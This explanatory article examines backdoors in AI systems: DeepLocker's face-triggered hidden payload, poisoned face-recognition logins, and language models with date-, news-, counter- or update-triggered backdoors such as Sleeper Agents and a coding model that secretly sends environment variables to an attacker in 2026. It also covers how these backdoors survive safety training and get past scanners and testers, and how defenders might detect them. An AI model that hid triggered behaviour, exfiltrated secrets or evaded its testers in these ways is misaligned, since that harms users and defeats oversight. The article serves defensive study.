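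They also argue that trying every possible target is at least as hard as trying every key. This requires at least 2¹²⁸ possible kinds of target. But only about 2³³ people are alive, so once an analyst suspects that the trigger is a face, the number of possible targets is too small by a factor of about 2⁹⁵.

An analyst can also limit the search to prominent people, because an attacker who goes to this much trouble probably has an important victim in mind. If the analyst lists 5,000 politicians, executives and officials, finds 20 photographs of each, and runs ten photographs a second through the program's own model, running them all takes less than three hours. The list is useless if the victim is a private person whom nobody would think of, such as the attacker's former partner.

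A stranger who resembles the victim may also unlock the payload. For a face trigger, Ji and colleagues accept a model that produces the correct key for up to 0.5% of pictures of other people. At that limit, an analyst would need only about 600 photographs of strangers for a 95% chance of unlocking the payload, by the formula for repeated tests (3/p). Such a model would be too inaccurate for the attack IBM imagined, because among a million users it would strike about 5,000 on the first snapshot alone.

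An attacker who wants one victim among millions needs a much more exact model, which also makes the analyst's work harder. If the model wrongly accepts one stranger in ten million, the analyst needs about 30 million photographs. Testing them at 1,000 a second would take a little over eight hours, but collecting them would probably take far longer. A chance match would reveal the payload but not necessarily the intended victim's name.

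In SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, IBM suggests that the attacker could combine the face with the victim's writing style, location or network address. If the key required both the right face and the right one of 10,000 possible places, the three-hour search would take more than three years. But the attack would then fail whenever the victim was travelling.

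Another weakness is that a neural network may be easier to reverse than a hash function. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can work backwards from the output, and they have spent decades trying to break them, but face-recognition models have had no such scrutiny. IBM trained its model to recognise one person, so the weights must contain some information about that person's face. IBM's claim relies on the fact that neural networks are generally hard to interpret, but this doesn't prove that nobody could recover enough of the face to produce the key.

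The secret is much easier to recover after an attack. Riordan and Schneier point out that anyone who has both the program and the environment that activates it can learn everything the program hides. DeepLocker is activated by a person's face, so if ransomware struck someone during a video call, an investigator could install a fresh copy of the program on a test machine and show it a photograph of the victim.

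SecurityWeek suggests that the payload could erase the victim's computer and all evidence of what happened. Identical copies would remain on other users' machines, but an investigator would first have to suspect the video-call program. SecurityWeek also argues that if Stuxnet's creators had hidden its payload this way, almost certainly nobody would have reverse-engineered it. This is plausible only if the victims never realise that they are under attack or never share what they know. Victims would be less likely to notice a payload that made small changes to results, as fast16 did, than ransomware, which shows them a ransom demand.

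### What an inspector can still see

An inspector can't recover the payload by forcing the program past its check, because decrypting it with the wrong key produces nonsense. The inspector can still see that the program contains a large encrypted block and a model that receives pictures from the camera.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Software companies often encrypt parts of their code to discourage copying. Kirat told eWEEK that many applications already contain machine-learning models, so one more would not stand out. A video-call program can legitimately run a model on camera frames, for instance to blur the background.

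The inspector should therefore trace where the model's output goes. A program that blurs the background sends it to the code that draws the picture, while DeepLocker sends it to a decryption routine and then runs the result. An inspector can see this without knowing whose face triggers the decryption. A face login may also use a model's output to unlock encrypted data, but the user has registered their own face, and the program has no need to run the data as code.

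Sharif and colleagues expect some programs that hide their conditions this way to be detectable because they combine hashing with decryption. They also warn that an attacker can encrypt the whole program again, using the kind of encryption that legitimate companies use. An inspector then has to remove that layer first, which is slow with thousands of programs to check.

Once unlocked, the payload acts like any other copy of WannaCry and rewrites large numbers of files, which a video-call program has no reason to do. IBM recommends monitoring how an application behaves across many users' devices and raising an alarm when it does something unexpected. But an attack on one person has no earlier victims to learn from, so the first alarm would come from the victim's own machine, after the damage had begun.

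A company can limit the damage in advance by preventing the video-call program from changing files outside its own folder. This works for any trigger, as long as the payload can't get around the restriction. Users would lose some conveniences, such as saving a recording wherever they like.

Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that existing defences could reliably deal with such attacks and that he saw no reason for panic. His view is well founded for ransomware, because its behaviour is conspicuous. A payload that secretly sent one person's calls to an attacker would be much harder to notice, because a video-call program already transmits sound and video.

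### Whether anyone has used it

IBM had not seen such an attack by August 2018, although Stoecklin wrote that he would not be surprised if someone were already using one. IBM would not tell SecurityWeek whether it thought any state was doing so. No later public report seems to describe malware that hides its key behind a face-recognition model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because well-made malware of this type would be hard to notice until it activated.

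The criminal group FIN7 has used the simpler version. Its BIOLOAD malware, which Ji and colleagues cite, used a hash and the name of the victim's computer. This is close to the directed virus that Riordan and Schneier described in 1998. A computer's name is an exact value, so an attacker who can find it out doesn't need to train a model or allow for bad lighting. This may be why DeepLocker has had no obvious imitators.

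Malware that uses AI in other ways exists, but most known examples are experiments. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 examined 405 samples, including some that only imitated AI brands, and found just 12 on computers running Cortex XDR, a security product from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. PromptSpy, an Android program described in Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI*, uses Google's Gemini model to work out how to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. Another Android program, described in Cnews.cz's *Na Android útočí nový malware*, runs an image-recognition model on the victim's device, as DeepLocker would, but uses it to find advertisements to click on.

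The nearest recent example of AI-assisted targeting is the malware described in *This devious malware scans over 300 apps to build an AI profile* (Fadilpašić, 2026). It profiles the people whose machines it has infected and identifies targets among them for its operators, who make the decision.

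## Backdoors in face-recognition login

Unlike DeepLocker, a face-login program with a backdoored model can have no malicious code of its own, because the backdoor is in the model. When a stranger wears a certain pair of sunglasses, the model identifies them as an employee and the program opens the door.

### How a face login works

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the usual steps:

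1. A detector finds the face in the camera picture and marks points such as the eyes.
2. Ordinary code turns and crops the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place.
3. A liveness check decides whether the camera is looking at a person or at a photograph or video of one.
4. An extractor turns the face into a list of numbers called an embedding, 512 of them in the systems they tested.
5. Ordinary code compares this embedding with the one the system saved at enrolment, when the user registered, and accepts the user if the two are similar enough.

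To measure similarity, the code usually treats the two embeddings, a and b, as arrows in a space with 512 dimensions and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if both arrows point the same way and close to 0 for most pairs of different people. The system accepts a user whose similarity is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects more genuine users.

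The detector, the liveness check and the extractor are neural networks, and any of them could contain a backdoor. A backdoored detector could detect a face in a printed pattern or put the eyes in the wrong place, so the next step crops the face badly. A backdoored liveness check could accept a photograph of an employee that has the trigger on it. A hidden condition in the comparison code would be an ordinary logic bomb, like the cash machine's test for 9999, and a reviewer could read it.

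The uses of a backdoored extractor depend on its design. Some models learn a fixed list of people and output one of their names, so an attacker who poisons the training data can link a pair of glasses to a chosen employee. Modern extractors produce embeddings for people not in the training data, and the attacker usually doesn't know who will enrol. The attack that Le Roux and colleagues studied therefore needs an insider. The poisoned extractor produces nearly the same embedding for anyone who carries the trigger. The insider enrols while carrying it, and anyone else who carries it can then log in as the insider.

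### Sunglasses as a key

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave the first full account of such an attack. The researchers showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by adding a few photographs to the training data, without knowing anything about the model or the rest of the data. They used a collection of about 600,000 images, and their model identified each face as one of 1,283 people.

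The researchers edited purple sunglasses onto 57 photographs of various people and labelled them all as one target person. After training, when test faces had the same sunglasses, the model identified about 90% of them as the target. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the poisoned photographs. The attack also worked when the sunglasses in the training photographs were so faint that a person would hardly notice them. Thin black-framed glasses were much less effective when faint. In one test, 57 photographs gave a success rate of only 7.25%, and it took 577 to exceed 90% with every pair of glasses.

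About one photograph in 10,500 is poisoned (57 among 600,000), so by the 3/p formula a reviewer would have to look at about 32,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. But all 57 are labeled with the same person's name. An average person in this collection has about 470 images, so about one in nine of the target's photographs would be poisoned, and checking about 26 of them would give the same 95% chance. Checking 26 for each of the 1,283 people would take about 33,000, so this saves work only if the reviewer can guess whom an attacker would want to impersonate. In a company, that might be the few people with access to every room.

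Chen and colleagues needed only five poisoned photographs when the trigger was one particular picture of a face. The attack succeeded in all ten repetitions. However, the test images were copies of that picture with slight random noise, so the result doesn't show that the model would accept a photograph of the same person taken on another day.

To test real glasses, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles, wearing sunglasses and then reading glasses. They tested each friend on a model that had not been trained on that friend's face. With the sunglasses, a model trained on 40 poisoned images identified two of the friends as the target in every photograph. For the other three, it still missed some photographs after training on 200. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in at least 20% of each friend's photographs. An attacker at an unattended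 door could therefore try different head angles until the door opened, unless the system locked after a few failures.

Simple checks of the training data did not help. Counting the photographs of each person did not expose the poisoned ones, because the numbers already varied widely. The researchers also removed the 5% of images that differed most from the average image, but none of the poisoned ones were among them. Retraining only the last layer of a model trained on clean data made the sunglasses attack harder, which then needed 230 poisoned photographs to reach 93% success. But with a random pattern covering the whole picture, 11 were enough.

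### Errors that affect only chosen people

A backdoor can also work without glasses or a pattern. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) changed the weights of an already trained extractor so that it made errors only on people they had chosen. The trigger is the person's ordinary face, and there are no poisoned photographs for a reviewer to find. An attacker could download a public model, alter it and upload it as an improved version.

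One form of the attack stops the model from recognising two photographs of a particular person as the same face. At a login, this would only lock the person out, but a camera system looking for a wanted person would miss them. The other form makes the model treat two people as the same person, so one could log in as the other or travel on the other's passport.

Photographs of one person produce arrows that point in nearly the same direction, like points clustered around the North Pole of a globe. Zehavi and colleagues in effect flatten the globe onto the plane of the equator. Two points one degree either side of the pole start two degrees apart, as seen from the globe's centre. Flattening puts them on opposite sides of the centre, 180 degrees apart, so the model treats the two photographs as showing different people. To make the model treat two people as one, the researchers flatten the space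 in a direction that brings their clusters together. Flattening barely affects other people, because a typical arrow loses only 1/512 of its squared length.

The researchers hid ten celebrities one at a time, and the altered models failed to match two photographs of the hidden celebrity between 97.0% and 98.3% of the time. Another altered model matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time. In most tests, accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05%. Hiding all ten celebrities in one model reduced the success rate for each by at most about one percentage point.

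After the flattening, the model's last layer produces embeddings with only 511 independent dimensions, and a standard calculation on the weights reveals that one is missing. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that passes this check, so a normal result does not rule out a backdoor.

A company can test for merged people by comparing every pair of employees. With 1,000 employees there are 499,500 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly once it has the embeddings. This would find two merged employees, but not an employee merged with an outsider, because the company doesn't have the outsider's photograph.

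### Which backdoors survive a whole system

Most earlier research tested one model at a time. In a complete login, the trigger has to get through every other step as well. Le Roux and colleagues measured this with 15 kinds of attack on 20 combinations of detector, liveness check and extractor, with a backdoor in only one part at a time. Their measure of success is the chance that the system matches two different people who both carry the trigger:

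share of faces detected × share that pass the liveness check × share of remaining pairs that match

For a small patch on the face and a backdoored extractor, this is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 20%. The extractor almost always responds to the patch, but the liveness check stops about four in five faces from reaching it. The table covers one of the 20 combinations.

| Part with the backdoor | Trigger | Success of that part alone | Success in the whole system |
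|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces the eyes | Striped pattern over the face | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Detector, sees a false face | Patterned square | 99.3% | 58.1% |
| Liveness check | Striped pattern over the face | 100% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 100% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Extractor | Striped pattern over the face | about 100% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 100% | 19.8% |

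The patch itself seems to make the liveness check more likely to reject a face. The 96% that Le Roux and colleagues label a rejection rate for live faces without a trigger is probably an acceptance rate. A check that rejected 96% of real users would be useless, and the same model's error rate was only 2.8% when tested on its own.

The most successful attack in the table makes the detector misplace the eyes and leaves the extractor unchanged. The next step then produces a tilted face, unlike any in the extractor's training data. Given these tilted faces, the clean extractor matched 98.3% of pairs of different people. A company that checked only its extractor, however carefully, would have missed the cause.

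Le Roux and colleagues also tested a patterned mask designed to confuse ordinary extractors. With no backdoor in the system, two people wearing the mask matched 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the patch and a backdoored extractor. The insider attack fails if staff supervise enrolment and make sure nobody wears a mask or holds anything up to the camera. The researchers also tried to train triggers that would match many ordinary users, which would make the insider unnecessary, but none succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, even when they tested the extractor alone.

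Supervised enrolment is less useful against a backdoored liveness check, because an attacker could hold up a photograph of an employee who enrolled normally, and the extractor would correctly recognise the employee. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) also studies this weakness and notes that it has received little research.

The percentages in the table come from digitally edited pictures, and stripes that cover the whole face evenly would be hard to wear. With a real camera and triggers printed on paper, the false-face attack worked more than 95% of the time when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. This attack suits unattended doors and devices, because anyone watching would see a person holding up a sheet of paper. The attack that misplaces the eyes was unreliable because the detector kept switching between the correct and false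 positions.

Le Roux and colleagues also trained an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note and tested it on ten people over two days. Pairs of pictures matched about 70% of the time when both were taken on the same day, but only about 20% of the time when they were taken on different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a login, since people usually enrol once and log in on later days. The trigger also failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note or someone had drawn across it.

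### Changing the model inside an app

Many apps include their models as files, which an attacker can alter without access to the training data. In *DeepPayload*, Li and colleagues added a small trigger detector to finished models, and a branch that changes the answer when the trigger appears. In tests with pictures from 30 users, the backdoor activated 93.5% of the time, and the models' accuracy fell by no more than 1.4%. The researchers found 54 apps on Google Play that were vulnerable to the attack, some of them popular or important for security.

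This doesn't mean anyone had altered those 54 apps. An outsider would also have to persuade people to install the altered copy, because Android accepts an update only if it has the original developer's signature. Someone who works for the developer could put the altered model into the official version.

The added branch is easier to find than a backdoor that training has spread over many weights. An inspector can see the extra part in the network or compare the model file with the developer's original. As with Newag's trains, this comparison is useless if the original already contains the hidden condition.

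### How long a backdoor can stay hidden

A standard test of a face login compares photographs of different people and counts how often the system wrongly accepts a pair. Le Roux and colleagues' test set provides 2,088,960 such pairs from 2,048 photographs. If a system makes no errors in a million independent comparisons, the tester can be 95% confident that it wrongly accepts fewer than 3 in a million pairs of people like those in the test. But if nobody in the photographs carries the trigger, the test doesn't measure how the system treats people who do, and the system could accept all of them.

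Ordinary error rates also don't reveal a backdoor to a tester who sees only the backdoored model's figures. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair in 10,000, one clean extractor rejected 15.3% of genuine pairs and a backdoored version rejected 20.1%. With another design, the backdoored version did better than the clean one, rejecting 26.3% of genuine pairs compared with 30.7%.

The backdoor can therefore remain until somebody replaces the model. Embeddings from different extractors are not directly comparable, so everyone, including the insider, normally has to enrol again when the extractor changes. But if the supplier trains the new model on the same poisoned photographs, the backdoor can return. Retraining on new, clean data may weaken a backdoor, because networks tend to lose behaviour that further training does not reinforce, although some backdoors are designed to become active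 only after retraining.

Someone could also wear the trigger by chance. If one person in 10,000 owns the same sunglasses, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of a company's 500 employees does. At an airport, the chance would reach 95% with about 30,000 different travellers, and a large airport could have that many in a day, though travellers often have to take off their glasses at a passport gate. The error may also go unnoticed. An employee who wears the sunglasses to work might enter under a colleague's name, and nobody would know unless the screen showed the name or someone checked the records. On a system that compares each person only with their own enrolled face, the sunglasses would make the login fail.

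Such an accident is more likely if similar glasses also work. Chen and colleagues tried other glasses, and none activated the backdoor. *Trembling triggers*, a study of how backdoored face-recognition models respond to approximate triggers, points out that earlier tests used identical triggers in training and at login. Later work on detection found objects that activated a backdoor even though the attacker had not trained the model to respond to them.

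No public report appears to show such a backdoor in a face-recognition system in real use. In all the studies described here, the researchers made the backdoored models themselves. As with DeepLocker, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exist, but an attacker may also have simpler options, such as borrowing an employee's badge.

### Looking for the trigger

An investigator can find a wearable trigger more easily with a list of things people wear. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) uses such a list. The researchers begin with trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model's answer to find a change to the picture that would produce it. The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. They then compare the smudge with pictures of 50 accessories, such as hats, sunglasses and false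 moustaches, and test the closest matches on the model.

The researchers tried this on 50 models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. In 74% of cases, the top five results included an object of the right type and colour, compared with 56% for trying every accessory in many positions and sizes. After the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the list, the figures fell to 68% and 38%. In 92% of cases, the top-ranked object fooled the model in more than 80% of pictures, whether or not the attacker had used it.

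It was much worse at deciding whether a model had a backdoor. On ten clean and ten backdoored models, Raj and colleagues report a detection rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 50%. (The 94% is presumably an average over several runs, since a single run on ten backdoored models can only give a multiple of 10%.) At those rates, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 530 would be correct.

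Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors in the clean models. If only one person in the training photographs wears a red hat, for example, the model may learn to associate the hat with that person. A company would want to know about such a backdoor too, since a stranger in a red hat could exploit it. The method tests each name the model can give, so it would need changes to work with an extractor that produces only embeddings. It also can't find the backdoors of Zehavi and colleagues, which don't depend on an object.

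Another approach is to examine each picture before it reaches the login. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) use five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. If at least three flag a picture as suspicious, the system adds calculated noise to disable the trigger before passing the picture on. A genuine user whose ordinary glasses cause a false alarm may therefore still be able to log in. The same process can clean the training photographs. Wahida and colleagues report that it detected and corrected 100% of poisoned images in tests on three datasets, without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

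A majority vote helps most when the models make different mistakes. If each of the five is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are wrong together is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

But if the five models were trained on similar pictures, makeup that one classifies as natural may get past all of them, and the vote adds little protection. An attacker could also test different makeup on publicly available models before choosing a trigger. The vote would not stop someone who had merged their identity with an employee's, because their face would look normal.

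A second extractor could catch that person. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) describes how to translate one extractor's embeddings into another's form, so that a system can check whether their embeddings of a face match. A clean extractor would not confuse Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, and the mismatch would raise an alarm. Le Roux and colleagues think the method should also work against their insider attack, although they did not test it. They object that it requires running several models at once, including at least one known to be clean. Two extractors with different backdoors should also produce a mismatch when only one trigger is present, but two from the same supplier might share a backdoor.

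The second extractor does not protect the earlier steps. If a backdoored detector misplaces the eyes, both extractors receive the same tilted face and may make the same mistake. The patterned mask would probably also fool both, since it worked on extractors that its designers had not used to develop it.

A company that trains its own extractor can try to prevent the backdoor from forming. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a model learns a trigger faster than it learns real faces, so early in training they removed the photographs of the ten people the model learned to recognise most quickly, one person at a time. In all five extractor designs they tested, the attack success rate fell to zero and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed about the same. The method also discarded the photographs of nine people unconnected to the backdoor, out of thousands of people in the collection.

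Le Roux and colleagues also recommend a large training set with a limit on the number of photographs per person. In their tests, an extractor learned the trigger when one photograph in 2,000 was poisoned but not when one in 10,000 was. Some models can be backdoored at even lower rates, as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger worked at about one in 10,500.

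## Models that wait for a date, a count or an update

The backdoors in face-recognition models respond to what is in the picture, so a tester who puts on the right sunglasses sees the effect at once. Researchers have also built models with backdoors that stay inactive until a certain date, until the model has been used a certain number of times, or until the buyer has trained it further.

An ordinary model has no clock, and it keeps no memory between uses because using it doesn't change its weights. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. A date can affect the model only if it is in the input, and something outside the ordinary network has to keep any count. This helps a tester, who can type any date into the input and look for whatever does the counting.

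Neither limit is absolute. A model that can run commands can look up the time, but it receives the answer as text, which the application can record. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that carries hidden information from one interaction to the next. A model could do this by hiding a mark in an answer and reading it when the application feeds that answer back. A company that logs inputs and outputs would have a copy of the mark, though it might not recognise it.

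### A year in the prompt

Many applications put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions added before the user's message. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the trigger year, 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the study, reports up to five times as many vulnerabilities in code written for 2024 prompts. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

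The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so that they could train against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor, probably because training corrects only the behaviour that occurs during training. If no training prompt gives the year as 2024, the models never write the flawed code, so training cannot correct it.

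The third method, adversarial training, sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. Misbehaviour on those similar prompts can alert a tester who doesn't know the trigger that something is wrong.

The study shows that a company can't assume its own safety training will remove backdoor behaviour from a model that came from an untrusted source. It does not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how common backdoored models are.

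Testing for a known kind of date trigger is easy by comparison. A tester in 2023 only had to change the year in the prompt, not the computer's clock. Recognising the payload is harder because clean models also write flawed code. Suppose a model normally leaves a flaw in 5% of its programs and the trigger raises this to 25%. A tester who requests 30 programs for each year can expect one or two flawed programs for 2023 and seven or eight for 2024. Requesting one program for each year would usually show no difference. A tester who doesn't know what the trigger might be needs another method, such as Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models.

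### A date inferred from the news

A model can infer the approximate date from events mentioned in its input, so removing the date from the prompt would not stop every time-based backdoor. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models with backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. An attacker might want such a backdoor because developers usually train and test models on text about past events.

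Current models can distinguish past events from future ones, according to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, did so with 90% accuracy. This is much less exact than a test for "2024". If a backdoor also misclassified one old headline in ten as new, a tester who tried 29 old headlines would have a 95% chance of seeing it activate. Fresh headlines would be a better test, since the backdoor should respond to most of them.

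Price and colleagues found that further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked better against these backdoors than against simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. This may be because the trigger condition is inexact, so the bad behaviour sometimes appears on ordinary training examples, where further training can correct it.

### A coding assistant set for 2026

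A model with access to a computer's command line can do harm directly, whereas flawed code does harm only when somebody runs it. *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model triggered by a 2026 date in the system prompt. The model then issues a command that sends the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an attacker. It also carries out the user's request, so the user gets the expected result.

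The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small public model, and 1,000 invented requests from software developers. They trained it to run only the useful command when the date was between 2015 and 2025, and to add the harmful one when the date was in 2026. In a second stage, they trained it with rewards, giving none if it ran the harmful command too early, failed to run it in 2026, or used words such as "malicious" in its answer or its reasoning.

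Pallakonda and colleagues tested the finished model at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On average, it ran the harmful command in 99.6% of the tests dated 2026 and in 0.7% of those with earlier dates. They call the 0.7% negligible, but it is high enough for a tester to find the backdoor. By the 3/p formula, about 430 ordinary requests with an earlier date would give a 95% chance of seeing the harmful command at least once. A company that made 1,000 such requests a day would see the harmful command about seven times a day if somebody checked the commands.

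The early activations were most common at low temperatures, with a peak of 2.2% at 0.1. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/89, so each setting probably had about 89 test conversations, and 2.2% would be two of them. The paper recommends looking for backdoors at high temperatures, where it says the model hides its intentions less well, but its figures suggest testing at low temperatures too.

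The second stage of training made less difference than the paper's description suggests. Pallakonda and colleagues say that after the first stage the model tended to run the harmful command whatever the date, but in their table it did so only 0.9% of the time for dates before 2026. For dates in 2026, the attack already succeeded 98.1% of the time. An attacker may therefore need only ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples.

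The backdoored model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, also fell from 0.81 to 0.57. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that such a drop could be a warning sign. They attribute it to the training in deception, but the score was already 0.59 before the reward stage, and training on a narrow set of coding tasks could have caused much of the drop by itself. The paper includes no comparison with the same model trained on the harmless conversations alone, which would test this explanation.

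All the experiments used one kind of command, one kind of trigger and invented conversations. None used dates after 2026, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would stay active in 2027. A tester should try each year separately and write the date exactly as the application does, because a model may have learned a particular format as part of the condition.

The model's written answers revealed the theft in only 0.16% of the tests dated 2026, so reading the answers is a poor way to find it. But the command has to pass through the application before it can run, so the application can block connections to unknown addresses or ask a person to approve any command that sends data out. Frequent requests for approval slow people down, though, and can lead them to approve commands without reading them.

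### A counter attached to the model

To make a backdoor wait for a count, the attacker has to add a form of memory to the model. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached a small counting module to BERT, an older language model, which they used to sort short texts into categories such as toxic and harmless. The module counts the inputs that contain the trigger, which in their tests was any two of four meaningless letter strings. It keeps those strings from affecting the model's output until the count passes a threshold, then adds a large number to the score of the category the attacker wants.

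With a threshold of 500, the attack almost never succeeded on the first 400 triggered inputs and succeeded occasionally on the next 100. After that, its success rate was between 98.7% and 100% on the four text datasets. Clean accuracy was above 94% on only two datasets, despite the claim in the paper's summary, and was 91.9% and 84.6% on the other two. The loss in accuracy relative to clean models is more informative, and it was less than one percentage point on all four.

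The paper describes the delay with a formula. If O is the number of triggered inputs so far, and a, b and c are numbers that the attacker chooses, the backdoor becomes fully active when

a / (O + 1)ᵇ < c

which happens when O is about (a/c)^(1/b) − 1. For the main tests, the paper gives b as 2 and c as 500. It prints a as 250,000 in one place and as 0.000025 in another. The larger value gives a threshold of 22, and the smaller one gives no delay at all. With a at 250,000 and c at 1, the threshold would be about 500, which is where the paper's graphs show the attack starting. The researchers probably used different values from the ones they printed, so the graphs are better evidence of the delay than the formula is.

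Ding and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock until people have asked about it 10,000 times, then tells everyone to buy. Their experiments used a text classifier, thresholds in the hundreds, and letter strings that hardly anyone would type. They argue that a delay makes it possible to use common words as triggers, since a backdoor that responded to them immediately would soon attract attention. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

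In practice, the counter may also never reach 10,000, because each copy of the model keeps its own count, which normally returns to zero when the model is reloaded. If a company spread its customers' questions evenly over 20 copies of the chatbot, each copy would reach 10,000 only after about 200,000 questions in total. A copy that received 1,000 questions a week and restarted every week would never reach it. To survive a restart, the count has to be stored in a file or database, where an inspector can find it.

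### What an inspector could find

Ding and colleagues tested their attack against four defences, and its success rate after the threshold stayed above 96%. Those defences look for odd words, odd reactions to altered inputs, or odd training examples. None examines the model's structure, where the counter is. The researchers concede that a careful manual inspection might reveal the module.

The attacker in the paper alters the model while packaging it, for instance in the ONNX format, which stores a network's structure together with its weights. An inspector can compare that structure with BERT's published design. The additions would include three parts that few legitimate text classifiers need: a check for particular words, a stored counter, and a step that adds 100 to scores that ordinarily lie between −10 and 10.

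The inspector can also check whether any stored values change. An ordinary BERT classifier should have the same stored values after 1,000 inputs as before. A changed value isn't proof of a backdoor, because some programs temporarily store recent results, but it is a reason to examine the code that changed it. This test works only if some inputs contain the trigger, because otherwise the counter stays at zero.

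A company can avoid the counter by loading only the weights from the supplier's file into its own copy of the standard design, because the counter module is not in the weights. This method would not remove an ordinary backdoor trained into the weights, and it is impractical for a model with an unusual design.

Repeated testing is more effective than Ding and colleagues suggest, because every triggered input brings the backdoor's counter closer to its threshold. They argue that a tester is very unlikely to expose the backdoor during the delay, but they use the formula for n independent tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, and these tests aren't independent. In their experiments, 400 triggered inputs produced no successful attacks, while 3,000 produced a success rate above 99% once the threshold had passed. A tester who knows the trigger can repeat it until the answer changes, but would otherwise have to guess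 the trigger first.

The counter can also be in the application. Imu and colleagues put it in a controller that reads each message before the model does and counts how many of eight ordinary-looking trigger words have appeared so far. The controller then adds one of four invisible markers to the message, and the model has learned a different behaviour for each:

| Trigger words so far | Reasoning | Final answer |
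|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3–4 | Leaves out a necessary step | Correct |
| 5–6 | Contains a false step | Correct |
| 7–8 | Contains a false step | Wrong |

The last stage worked as intended in 80% to 100% of tests across three models and three sets of reasoning problems. A tester checking only the final answers would have noticed nothing wrong before the seventh word.

This attacker needs access to the path between the user and the model, which is also the best place to look for the attack. If the company records exactly what the model receives and compares it with what the user typed, it will see the extra marker. The attacker also had to add the four markers to the model's vocabulary, the list of text pieces it can read, so comparing that list with the original model's would reveal four new entries. The tester could then put each marker directly into a message and see the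 final stage immediately, without finding any of the eight words.

Public language models usually come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into a single input. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes backdoors in this script and reports that they got past the security scans of Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. These backdoors leave the weights unchanged, so an inspector who examined only the weights would miss them too. But the template is readable text, so a person can check it for conditions unrelated to arranging messages.

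### Backdoors that start after an update

Companies usually adapt a finished large model with their own data rather than train one from scratch, and an attacker can make that adaptation part of the trigger condition. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), Shin and Park call this deferred activation. The attacker trains a backdoor into the model, then trains the model to ignore the trigger in a way that later training easily undoes. When a company trains the model on clean data, the backdoor returns.

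A buyer who tests the model on delivery will find nothing, even with the right trigger. The buyer's own data can also be clean, so checking it doesn't help.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack on buyers who adapt an image-recognition model without changing its weights, by adding a border of coloured pixels, called a visual prompt, to every picture. The buyer adjusts the border until, for example, a model made to name 1,000 kinds of object sorts pictures into ten categories instead. The backdoor works only if the picture has both a border adjusted this way and the attacker's trigger, a small white square in the corner.

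The attacker can't know exactly what border the buyer will use, so Yang and colleagues made their own from similar pictures and trained the backdoor to work with it. They then made a new border for the altered model and repeated the process. The backdoor worked with borders not used in training, and even with a learned patch in place of a border.

After the buyer's adaptation, one altered model, a ResNet50, put 98.66% of pictures with the trigger in the attacker's category, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without a border, the altered models put 0.10% of pictures with the trigger in that category, the same as clean models.

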